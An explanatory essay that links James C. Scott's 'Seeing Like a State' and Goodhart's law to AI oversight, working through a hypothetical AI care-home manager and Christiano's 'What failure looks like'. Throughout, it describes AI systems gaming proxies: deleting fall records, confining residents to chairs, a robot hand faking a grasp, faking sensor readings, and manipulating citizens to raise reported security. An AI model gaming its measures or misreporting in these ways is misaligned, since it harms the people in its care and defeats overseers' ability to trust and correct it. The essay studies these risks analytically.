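# Legibility demands from AI oversight and the risk of reshaping the world to be measurable

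## What it means to make the world measurable

People who use an AI system have to judge it from the outside, by its test results, its logs and whatever figure they asked it to improve, and they reward or correct it accordingly. But a figure can improve for bad reasons. For example, a system under pressure to score well might change its surroundings until they score well, or until they are simple enough to score at all, without making anyone better off. People who study governments have long worried about this problem, and people who study AI now do too.

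In a hypothetical care home, 40 residents have a total of 20 falls a quarter. The owners let an AI manager run the home, including setting the rotas, instructing the staff and keeping the records. They score it only on the quarterly count of falls. A year later, the count is 5.

The starting figure of 20 falls a quarter is realistic for a home with 40 residents. Rakugi, Sugimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Statement on falls in long-term care facilities by the Japan Geriatrics Society*, reviewed studies of such homes and put the average at about two falls per resident per year. The owners cannot tell from the count how the manager got it down to 5.

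### Physiotherapy, silence and chairs

The manager might have paid for better physiotherapy, which trains residents' strength and balance so that they are steadier and fall less. Trials give some support for this. In a trial of 221 residents described by Rakugi and colleagues, strength and balance training cut the rate of falls by 55% compared with usual care. A smaller trial, which used virtual-reality exercise games, cut it by 69%. In our example, those results would reduce 20 falls to about 9 or about 6. A trial among residents with dementia found no difference in falls. A drop from 20 to 5 would therefore be larger than in any of these trials, and should make the owner a little suspicious.

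Or the staff might have stopped recording falls, so that residents still fall 20 times a quarter but the database holds 5 entries. Nursing homes do underreport falls. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report from the inspector general of the US health department, examined falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among residents covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme. It also found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls, so families who chose a home for its low rate were quite possibly choosing one that underreported falls.

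The last possibility is that the manager had the staff keep residents in their chairs. They serve lunch at the armchairs, no longer take residents on the afternoon walk, and steer anyone who stands up back into their seat. The count of 5 is now accurate, but life in the home is worse.

There is a real counterpart in hospitals, where administrators have pressed nursing staff to reach zero falls. *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients* (King, Pecanac and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 nurses and nursing assistants under this pressure, who came to fear falls and restricted the patients most at risk of one. Such restrictions can seriously harm patients. One Ohio patient in KFF Health News' *'Fear Of Falling'* repeatedly spent three days in a hospital bed and then needed three months of rehabilitation to walk again.

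The example assumes that the chairs work, and they may not. *Belt restraint reduction in nursing homes*, the design paper for a study of restraint belts, cites evidence that falls do not increase when homes cut back on restraints, and that restraints can lead to falls as well as pressure sores, muscle loss and depression. However, one study in the review by Rakugi and colleagues recorded yearly fractures in about 11% of residents who could walk and under 3% of those who could not. The two groups surely differ in other ways too, but a home could still look safe once its residents can no longer stand.

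Physiotherapy is a real improvement, and the missing entries make the record false. Keeping people in chairs is an example of what the following sections call simplifying the environment, which means changing the world so that it scores better or is easier to score, without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

### A better number and an easier number

The phrase "scores better or is easier to score" covers two separate gains, and the chairs bring both. The home has 5 falls a quarter instead of 20, and the count is easier to obtain and to predict. One carer can watch forty people in a lounge, whereas forty people wandering between bedrooms, kitchen and garden need much more watching. The count is easier to predict because it varies less. If falls happen independently of one another, a home that averages 20 a quarter will usually have between about 11 and 29, and a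 home that averages 5 will usually have between about 1 and 9, so a forecast of next quarter's count will have a smaller error.

A care home can become easier to monitor without becoming safer. It might send everyone to bed at seven so that the night staff can count heads in five minutes, with no effect on falls. If the owners rewarded the manager for accurate forecasts instead of for few falls, the manager would have no incentive to prevent falls, because a resident who is certain to fall tomorrow is as easy to forecast as one who is certain not to.

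Legibility is how easily an outside overseer can see, record and compare what happens in a system or a place. The political scientist James C. Scott popularized this sense of the word in a history of states that remade land and people so that officials could count them. Machine legibility is how easily an AI system, rather than its human overseer, can read and act on its surroundings. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Pressure sensors under every floor of a care home would make it much more readable for an AI manager but might not help a visiting inspector, who could learn plenty from talking to a night nurse that no sensor picks up.

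Making something more legible, in either sense, does not have to simplify it. Residents can walk over sensors all day without living any differently. Simplification begins when somebody changes how they live to make the readings tidier.

Oversight means the tests, monitoring, audits and rewards that people use to judge and correct an AI system. In the care home, it is the quarterly count and whatever the owners do in response. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about, which here is something like good care.

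The number of falls is a fairly loose proxy for harm. Most falls do little lasting physical damage, and *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* reports that 1.4% end in a fracture. The count can even rise while other outcomes improve. In one trial that Rakugi and colleagues include, doctors, nurses and care staff drew up joint care plans for residents, and falls rose by 37% while unplanned transfers to hospital dropped by 47%. An AI manager scored only on falls would have had reason to cancel the programme.

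### Goodhart's law

The general problem is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later and from other people. Goodhart's wording is more useful here because it says that the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to indicate is what fails. In the home with the chairs, the count still measures falls exactly, but a low count no longer indicates good care.

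Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which such a link can fail.

The most basic form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. If a company with a hundred care homes rewards the ten with the fewest falls, some of those ten will just have had a lucky quarter. Only a perfect measure would avoid this entirely.

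In the extremal variant, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Fewer falls may well go with better care in ordinary homes, where anybody would have checked, but nobody checked whether this holds in homes where no one stands up.

The causal variant arises when the regulator, meaning whoever sets and uses the metric, intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. The regulator might act on a shared cause of the two, on a step between them, or on the metric alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call the last form metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who alters grades.

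The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In the formal version, the regulator's incentive leads an agent to find and change a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant.

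Manheim and Garrabrant have no separate category for simplification, but the chairs fit their scheme well enough. They are chiefly a cobra effect, because the owners assumed that residents move about and the manager changed that. Movement is also a shared cause of both falls and much of what makes life in the home worth living, so reducing it reduces both. If the owners had ordered the chairs themselves, the case would be causal. The state it ends in also makes it extremal. The false record is metric manipulation by an agent. The regressional variant covers neither the chairs nor the false record.

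An auditor who compares the records with the facts will expose the missing entries but certify the chairs, because the chairs are recorded accurately.

### Whether proxies are to blame

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, Neth accepts both the word "proxy" and the use of proxies to guide decisions when the real goal is too complicated to measure, so the definition above still stands. Neth objects to maximising a proxy, and examines the conditions under which doing so ends badly.

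The argument builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. True utility can depend on every feature, but the proxy for it depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that as the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest value. If such a feature were still above its minimum, reducing it a little would make room for more of a feature that the proxy includes.

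Neth uses an example to show that minimising everything outside the proxy is not always worse than leaving things alone. True value is happiness, x, plus beauty, y, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

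Neth considers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for when harm follows far too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature outside the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. When this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would.

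A home whose residents still walk about probably meets the condition, if no reduction in falls could make up for a life spent entirely in a chair, but a neglected home where hardly anyone gets up might not. The result describes only where maximisation ends, not how soon the damage begins, and Neth concedes that the model leaves out strategic behaviour. The proxy in the model always reflects the true state of the world, so the model covers keeping residents in chairs to reduce falls but not leaving falls out of the record.

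### Specification gaming

AI researchers found these problems in their own systems and called them specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training reward or a task's score, it is usually called reward hacking.

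The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People play it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

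Researchers have since moved on to language models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to train models to cheat on these problems, but this doesn't show how often today's agents cheat.

The boat exploited the course without changing it, so it is a good example of specification gaming but a poor one of simplification. Other examples in Krakovna and colleagues are closer to the care home. A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, which produced a false record. Their closest example to the chairs is a hypothetical traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying its users and nudges them towards destinations that are easier to reach.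 The users get where they now want to go, and the reward is as high as if the system had given better directions.

Judging AI systems by what people can see and score could push those systems to reshape the world to suit the measure, for example by keeping care home residents in chairs to lower the fall count. Some writers expect this because states did much the same and capable AI would have better means of doing it. Paul Christiano's scenario of AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure is a well-known version. Others defend legibility because overseers cannot correct what they cannot see, and they would accept some simplification in exchange. Another reply is that AI can judge places nobody has simplified, since a system able to read the nurses' notes and talk to the residents has less need of a fall count. The outcome may also depend on how people design the oversight, particularly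 whether it rewards a manager for keeping residents in chairs.

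## How states remade land and people so they could be counted

The comparison between AI and states draws mainly on Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argues that officials in early modern states knew very little about who lived in the places they ruled, what those people owned and how much they harvested. To tax and conscript people, the officials drew up simplified records, which had to leave out almost everything. Such records do little harm when they are only used to describe, but officials also used them to decide who owed tax and whose claim a court would hear. Anything that didn't fit the records then became a nuisance to officials or an expense to its owner. Over time, the land and the people came to resemble the records, and nobody reading the records would notice if something important they had left out was lost.

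### The forest in the accounts

Scott's opening example is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Officials valued a forest mainly for the yearly revenue from its timber and firewood. Peasants also grazed animals in the forest and gathered fodder, thatch, fruit, medicinal bark and resin, but none of this appeared in the accounts.

The foresters first had to find out how much wood they had. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and mark every tree with the matching nail. They started with a known number of nails, so they could work out how many trees of each size there were from the nails left over. Foresters also calculated how much wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, would hold at a given size and age, and put the results in tables. An official could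 then use the count and the tables to estimate a forest's yield from a desk.

The tables suited a forest of identical trees, but the real woods mixed species and ages, so the foresters remade the woods to fit. They cleared the underbrush and replanted with a single species, typically Norway spruce or Scotch pine, in straight rows and all at the same time. Anyone could count the trees in such a forest, and crews could thin and fell it by following a few standard instructions.

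The single-species forests also made money at first. *Seeing Like a State* reports splendid first harvests, and *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of the book by the economist Brad DeLong, says the forest owners prospered for "the first century or so". The decline took that long to appear because conifers need about 80 years to mature. Scott's figures for it come from the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in the 1960s that many pure stands had grown excellently in the first generation but much worse in the second. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, the ground commonly dropped by one or two site classes, which are foresters' grades of productivity, and production fell by 20% to 30%.

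Scott's explanation is that the first crop lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. After foresters cleared the underbrush and dead wood, there were fewer insects, birds and mammals, and fewer nutrients returned to the soil. Trees of the same age knocked each other over in storms, and a pest that fed on spruce could spread through the whole forest. To replace some of what the clearing had removed, foresters later put up nest boxes for birds and raised ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

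In the care home, keeping residents in chairs makes their lives worse from the first day. The forest was a harder case for an overseer, because its owners got exactly what they wanted from it for decades. Only the peasants lost out immediately, and the accounts did not include their losses.

### Fields, surnames and villages

States simplified land ownership in the same way. Scott imagines a village where each family has the right to farm certain plots in the main growing season, everyone may graze animals on them after the harvest, and the villagers redivide the plots every seven years according to family size. A tax surveyor needs one person to owe the tax on each plot, so he records a single owner. Once the courts recognise only the person in the register, the neighbours' grazing rights have no legal standing, and each plot really does have one owner.

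Permanent surnames are a milder case, and Scott doesn't count them as a disaster. Many people in the Spanish Philippines had none, which made it hard for officials to trace taxpayers. In 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, had a catalogue of surnames drawn up and sent pages of it to local officials, who gave out the names. Because each town worked from its own pages, nearly everyone in some places ended up with a surname starting with the same letter. Clavería told officials to reject documents without the new names and teachers to stop pupils using any others, and the names stuck.

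Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved about five million farmers and their families into planned villages. Nyerere argued that the state could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to scattered homesteads. Concentrated villages were also easier to tax. Officials placed many villages beside all-weather roads so that they could reach them, but the soil there often didn't suit the farmers' crops. According to the passages DeLong quotes from *Seeing Like a State*, farmers lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests, crowding encouraged cholera and livestock disease, and herders had to bring their cattle to a single place, which ruined the pasture. Many people fled, smuggled or complied slowly, which limited the damage.

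A scheme can also fail at its public purpose and still do what its overseers want. Soviet collective farms were bad at growing food, but they worked for Stalin because, as Scott notes, they let the state decide what farmers planted, hold down their wages and take the grain.

### Four conditions and local knowledge

Scott argues that a full disaster requires four conditions together. Officials must have simplified nature and society enough to administer them. They must also hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign a whole society on scientific lines. The state must be authoritarian enough to force the design on people, and civil society must be too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or colonial rule. Simplified records such as a census are, on their own, ordinary tools of government, and Scott accepts that welfare states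 depend on them as much as dictatorships do.

The plans fail because they leave out local knowledge, which Scott calls *metis*, from the Greek. It is practical skill and familiarity with a place, which people pick up by doing and can't fully write down as rules. Scott saw an example while living in a Malaysian village, where red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An elderly neighbour, Mat Isa, set out dry palm fronds where small black ants would lay their eggs, and later leaned the egg-filled fronds against the tree. The black ants hatched, drove out the red ones and left the mangoes alone. Mat Isa's method depended on years of watching those particular insects, and a national agricultural manual would be unlikely to include it.

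Formal systems also rely on such knowledge without recording it. When Parisian taxi drivers wanted to protest, they obeyed every traffic regulation, and traffic stopped. Its normal flow had depended on the drivers' judgement about which rules to bend. An official who forces everyone to follow the written plan may therefore destroy the informal habits that made the plan look workable.

### The English window tax

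Officials did the remaking in all these cases, but Scott mentions a French tax on doors and windows that led peasants to do it themselves, by building houses with as few openings as they could. Better data exist on England's window tax. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) uses local tax records to measure how people responded to it.

England introduced a window tax in 1696, using the number of windows as a proxy for a house's value. It was a poor proxy. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 a year could have more windows than a London house renting for £500. But windows were very legible, because anyone could count them from the street. An earlier tax on hearths had required inspectors to go inside and count the fireplaces, which people hated.

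From 1747, there was no window charge on a house with nine or fewer windows. The charge for a house with 10 to 14 was sixpence for every window, including the first nine, so the tenth window cost five shillings a year, more than 1% of an average annual income. The rate jumped again at 15 and at 20 windows. If people were altering their houses to avoid the tax, there should be more houses than expected with 9, 14 or 19 windows.

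Oates and Schwab looked at 496 homes from 1747 to 1757, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. They then looked at 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire from 1761 to 1765, after Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows.

| Period | Last count before the rate rises | Share with one window fewer | Share at that count | Share with one window more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1747–57 | 9 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
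| 1747–57 | 14 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1747–57 | 19 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 1761–65 | 7 windows | 5.1% | 27.4% | 2.9% |

Only 3.0% of the earlier sample had seven windows. The two samples come from different parts of England, so local building styles could explain some of the difference, but it would be quite a coincidence for those styles to peak exactly where the tax did. The historian Dorothy George also found that the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven windows fell by nearly two-thirds when the tax was extended to them in 1766.

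These peaks could in principle come from false records. Oates and Schwab mention French army records that showed too many men just under the minimum height for conscription and too few just over it, presumably because heights were recorded falsely. Window records could also be false, since householders hid windows until the collector had left, and assessors took bribes. The study therefore starts in 1747, when Parliament brought in a fine of 20 shillings for each window that a householder blocked up and reopened without telling the surveyor. There is also direct testimony that people changed the houses themselves. In 1848 the president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that people in nearly every house on one Soho street had hired him to reduce the number of windows.

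To estimate the losses the tax caused, Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households and adjusted the model until it roughly matched the Ludlow-era figures. In the simulation, the tax cut the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1 and led about 30% of households to stop at 9 or 14. Households' losses beyond the tax they paid equaled 13.4% of the revenue. For the households that stopped at 9 or 14 windows, these losses equaled 62% of the tax they paid. Those that stopped at nine gave up light and air but paid no tax on their windows.

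These figures are rough, and they are based on what households would have paid for windows, so they leave out diseases that people in unventilated rooms passed on to others. A doctor traced a 1781 typhus outbreak in Carlisle that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could. One of the paper's reviewers advised treating that diagnosis with caution, but by 1846 medical officers were petitioning Parliament to end the tax on health grounds. The tax was particularly harmful in city tenements because it treated a whole building as one house and charged the landlord, who could save money by bricking up tenants' windows.

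Nobody in Parliament wanted dark houses, and there was no grand plan to impose them. England was not a dictatorship of the kind Scott describes, and its citizens could complain loudly enough to get the window tax repealed in 1851, though that took 155 years. So the harm needed only the first of Scott's four conditions, a simplified record, plus a payment that depended on it. The harm was far smaller than in Tanzania or the Soviet Union, which fits Scott's view that the other three conditions turn a distortion into a catastrophe.

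### Problems with the forest story

Scott's account simplifies the history of the forests. Many of the woods that the foresters replaced were in poor condition because villagers had grazed animals in them, felled trees and raked up leaf litter for generations. Conifers were among the few valuable trees that would grow well on the worn-out soil. Scott does mention that foresters first saw spruce as a way to restore overused woods, but his book can easily leave readers picturing a flourishing ancient forest.

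Officials justified the new forestry by pointing to a wood shortage, the *Holznot*. German historians have argued since the 1980s about whether it was real, and Joachim Radkau doubts that it was. If the shortage was serious, the foresters were solving a real problem, and Scott gives them little credit for that. Scott's case is stronger if officials exaggerated the shortage as a pretext to push peasants out of the woods.

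The forestry profession was aware of what it was doing. Edmund von Berg, a senior forester, published a book in 1844 on how spruce and pine were displacing broadleaved woods in northern Germany. Karl Gayer, a professor in Munich, made an influential case for mixed forests in 1886. Foresters kept planting spruce, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to stop them.

The claim of decline needs the most care. Scott calls the worst outcomes *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans took up that word around 1980 for damage they blamed on air pollution, and the forests did not die. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported that spruce and beech stands on some of the oldest experimental plots in central Europe were adding 10% to 30% more wood a year than in 1960. They attributed this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, so the soil damage that Plochmann described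 could still be real. But the claim that spruce yields generally fall with each generation looks doubtful.

Scott's other claim, that uniform forests are fragile, has held up much better. Germany lost roughly half a million hectares of tree cover to drought, storms and bark beetles between 2018 and early 2021, and spruce stands were among the worst hit.

### Did Scott pick only failures?

The book's subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, so it is fair to ask about schemes that didn't fail. DeLong asks why Scott started with German forestry rather than English farming. English farmers in the agricultural revolution experimented systematically to learn which crop rotations and mixtures gave the best lasting yields, and careful measurement encouraged them to vary their crops.

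One possible reason for the difference is how long the damage takes to appear. A farmer who exhausts a field finds out within a few harvests, but a forester who exhausts the soil under spruce won't live to see the second crop mature. If that is right, measurement is most dangerous where the damage appears long after the good figures.

Scott's book gives good evidence that simplified records can remake the world and hide the damage, but very little evidence of how common this is, because it is mainly a collection of disasters. Scott does describe the forest as a parable, and he includes simplifications that lasted, such as surnames and land registers. But he derived his four conditions from schemes that had failed, and did not look for countries that met all four and came out well. State standards may also have done a lot of good. One suggestion in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online journal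 that hosted a debate with Scott in 2010, was that they helped the Industrial Revolution along.

### Whether markets do it too

Scott says that the book's lessons apply to standardization by markets as much as by governments. DeLong calls this "at best undemonstrated". In much of his review, DeLong complains that Scott repeats Friedrich Hayek's arguments without properly acknowledging him. Hayek, an economist, held that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. DeLong's complaint is about credit. If anything, this view of planning deserves to be taken more seriously because two writers reached it by different routes.

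The objection about markets is stronger. Scott criticises the bland tomatoes that growers developed for machines to spray and pick. DeLong answers that shoppers get a lower price in return for the lost flavour. Local knowledge also survives throughout large companies, from the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan to a pilot's hours in a flight simulator. On this view, firms that try to turn workers into automatons usually fail and lose their business to competitors who value skill. Some skills also deserve to go, and Scott agrees that few people miss lighting fires with flint once they have matches.

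The political scientist Henry Farrell disagreed. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), he wished Scott had spelled out his differences with Hayek, but thought the reasons for them were in the book and some were compelling. *Markets and Metis*, a 2024 paper, locates the split in how Scott and Hayek saw prices. Both thought central planning destroys knowledge. Hayek therefore considered the price system indispensable, whereas Scott thought capitalist markets also simplify in harmful ways.

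Competition protects people from a bad simplification only if they can notice it and leave. DeLong has the stronger argument about tomatoes, because a shopper can taste the difference and buy something else. The landlords of the London and Edinburgh tenements were also private businesses, responding sensibly to a tax, but the tenants who lost their windows were often too poor to move.

*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay co-written by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, extends Scott's argument to software companies and AI. Many of its examples resemble bricked-up windows more than planned villages. Restaurants name themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to suit searches in mapping apps, songwriters move the chorus towards the start to suit Spotify's algorithms, and Amazon drivers hang phones in trees to fool the system. These are anecdotes, and the essay does not measure how common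 they are. It also goes further than Scott by concluding that running society through rigid systems was always bound to fail. Scott reserved that judgement for cases that met all four of his conditions.

Companies can also misread people without changing them. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 27% of Facebook users felt that the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, and another 11% had no categories. Facebook had given Rinehart, who is white, an "African-American multicultural affinity". He had no reason to do anything about it, unlike the householders of Ludlow, for whom each extra window could cost money.

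In Scott's account, Prussian officials simplified forests so that they could understand them themselves. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* adds to this mainly by arguing that, with AI, people hand over the work of making the world legible, and other automated tools may then act on the result. The world becomes legible to a machine, but "not to the person who actually is in charge".

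## The argument that capable AI would do the same

The officials Scott describes simplified forests on purpose, so that they could manage them from a desk. The argument that capable AI would do something similar assumes that people will reward AI systems for measurable results and that the systems will become very good at getting them, even if nobody wants a simpler world. The best-known version is Part I of *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, posted online in March 2019. The post doesn't mention Scott or legibility, and its argument needs an extra premise to reach the conclusion that AI would simplify the world.

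### You get what you measure

Christiano starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less use to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. There is a similar gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. Christiano's argument then goes roughly like this:

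1. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure easily over a short time, and institutions already lean towards those goals.
2. Machine learning widens the gap between these goals and the rest, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
3. People try to harness this power by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about. Over time, the proxies and the real goals come apart.
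4. For a while, people patch the problem. They notice failures, choose better proxies and ban particular abuses.
5. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to patch by thinking about it. They hand the patching over to trial and error as well, and that also pursues something easy to measure.
6. Large attempts to fix things then meet opposition from millions of AI systems, each pursuing its own simple goal.

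In one of Christiano's own examples, the police set out to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. Eventually they do this by creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. In the same future, companies profit largely by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and stealing. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world. Legislation weakens voters' ability to see problems.

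There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind the others. The AI systems also aim to make the economy look prosperous, so economic figures would not be a useful warning.

Police forces have done some of this without AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. At one point New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures are rough because they come from a podcast, but they suggest that a proxy can show about twice the real improvement. That is bad, but it is far from a loss of human control.

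### The extra premise

Christiano's police mostly falsify the record. Making people feel safe when they aren't is like leaving entries out of the care home's records. Only the coerced citizens seem much like the residents in chairs. So even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that AI systems would raise their scores in ways that harm people, which they could do without simplifying anything.

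A capable AI would simplify the world only if doing so were an easier way to raise the score than improving the world. The overseers would also have to miss what people lose, or see it and not count it.

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose the care home could bring its count of falls down to 5 by providing physiotherapy for £40,000 a year, keeping residents in chairs for £2,000, or deleting entries for nothing. A manager that picks the cheapest option deletes entries. If the owners start auditing the records and fine the home £50,000 a year for false ones, keeping residents in chairs becomes the cheapest option, so the audit alone would correct the records but leave residents worse off. Physiotherapy becomes the cheapest only if the owners also notice that residents have stopped walking and charge the home more than £38,000 a year for it.

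Christiano makes a related argument in a passage that Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, quotes in the comments on Christiano's post. If people judge an AI system through sensors, the system can either make the world good or control what reaches the sensors. Controlling the sensors should be much easier, because a picture of the world has to meet far fewer constraints than the world itself. That is a reason to expect AI systems to fake what the sensors show. Simplifying the world is presumably harder than faking, since something real has to change, but often still easier than improving it.

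In the same comments, Donald Hobson imagines an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights and has to minimise jams. It sends drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. This closely resembles the care home with the chairs, since the count is accurate but the drivers are worse off. Another imagined system, which has to cut crime rates, makes the crime report forms longer, so fewer people fill them in.

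Hobson's most extreme example, in a comment on Clarke's post, is a weather-forecasting AI that aims to freeze the Earth at absolute zero because a block of ice is so predictable. Whether an AI would simplify the world in this way depends heavily on how hard it is to do. For any forecaster we are likely to see soon, buying more weather stations would be far easier than freezing the planet. Small simplifications, such as longer forms, could already be easy to make.

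The Prussian foresters could not see the soil wearing out under the spruce. They could see the peasants but left them out of their accounts. The premise about losses holds if overseers either cannot see a loss or do not count it. It is likely to fail where the overseers have to live with the results. A mayor who drives to work, for example, would soon find out about the circles.

### Speed, reach and refusal

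States have pursued bad proxies for centuries, and people have mostly coped. An AI system might do more damage than a ministry because it can act faster and in more places, and needs fewer people who could refuse to go along. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) discusses all three differences. AI systems can work without rest and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. Anyone with enough computers can copy them, whereas Beckmann needed assistants to walk through the forest with nails.

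Refusal probably matters most. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials use discretion when they apply the law, and that soldiers and police can question or refuse orders. Governments know this and are careful not to antagonise them too much. AI officials that stayed under a government's control would not build up their own power or object on moral grounds, which is why a government might prefer them. Scott describes many people who bent the rules, stalled or ran away. A Tanzanian official who saw that the soil at the new village was poor could have quietly left a few families where they were, but an automated official would do that only if somebody had designed it to.

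Greater speed could also help people notice the damage. The foresters who planted spruce never saw the second crop. If an AI system did the same damage in two years, those responsible would still be in their jobs to see it. Clarke considers this but suspects that faster change is worse on balance, because institutions act slowly even after something has alarmed them.

### Dantzig's diet and other objections

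Critics of Part I argue that people often apply a new method too widely but stop when they notice it giving silly answers, and that computers have not made anyone forget about love or justice. Their example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly.

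Defenders of Part I reply that Dantzig could check the recommended diet before following it. The simplex algorithm only gave advice, whereas the AI systems Christiano describes take actions, and by the time the problem is serious they run most of the economy, which is unprecedented. Anyone can see that a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar is wrong, but residents sitting quietly and uninjured in a care home lounge could appear well cared for even if they weren't.

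Clarke offers some precedents on the other side. Farming arguably made most people's lives worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, but farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and could not easily go back. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reasons to trade land for guns and tools, since tribes without guns fared terribly in the Musket Wars. The British then used the land to bring in settlers, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over a country where only Māori had lived about a century earlier. These cases show that people can lose control through a series of sensible choices. They are weaker evidence about AI and proxies, and Clarke calls this kind of reasoning far from decisive.

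Another objection is that if the problem builds up gradually, some of it should have been visible by the end of 2019, when companies already used plenty of machine learning. Defenders answered that AI still had only a minor effect on the economy. They also pointed to complaints about unfair algorithms as an early sign, because nobody can measure fairness properly. This second answer is not very convincing, because an unfair algorithm can misjudge people without changing them, as Facebook's advertising categories did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also questions one of Clarke's examples, biased predictive policing, because he is not sure that people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make their users more predictable would be much better evidence, if it is true.

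Critics also ask why the line between measurable and unmeasurable goals should matter more than any other. Machine learning was also bad at working out causes and at problems with little data. A country's economy, for example, provides at most a few hundred data points on its GDP. One could tell a story of slow disaster about each weakness. Defenders reply that researchers will probably overcome the others, while getting AI systems to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, looks like the hardest to fix. That was a guess in 2019, but later progress supports the part about data, since language models now learn from huge amounts of ordinary text that nobody had to label.

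The same language models raise a harder problem for Christiano's argument, because they can follow quite vague instructions. Before such models were common, Tobias Baumann commented on Christiano's post that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, so the bias towards measurable goals may be a limitation of then-current methods. Christiano agreed that the bias was not a necessary feature of AI and said that the post described what was most likely to go wrong. A system trained by rewarding work that people approve of could also understand exactly what they meant by an instruction and still aim for their approval rather than to fulfil it.

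### Using AI to correct course

Shulman doubts that the slow decline in Part I could last. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly try to do what people want, people will immediately use them to build better ones and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people have already lost the power to undo such things, they will soon lose nearly all control. Shah likewise expects people to solve Part I by default, because AI can improve human reasoning as well as compete with it.

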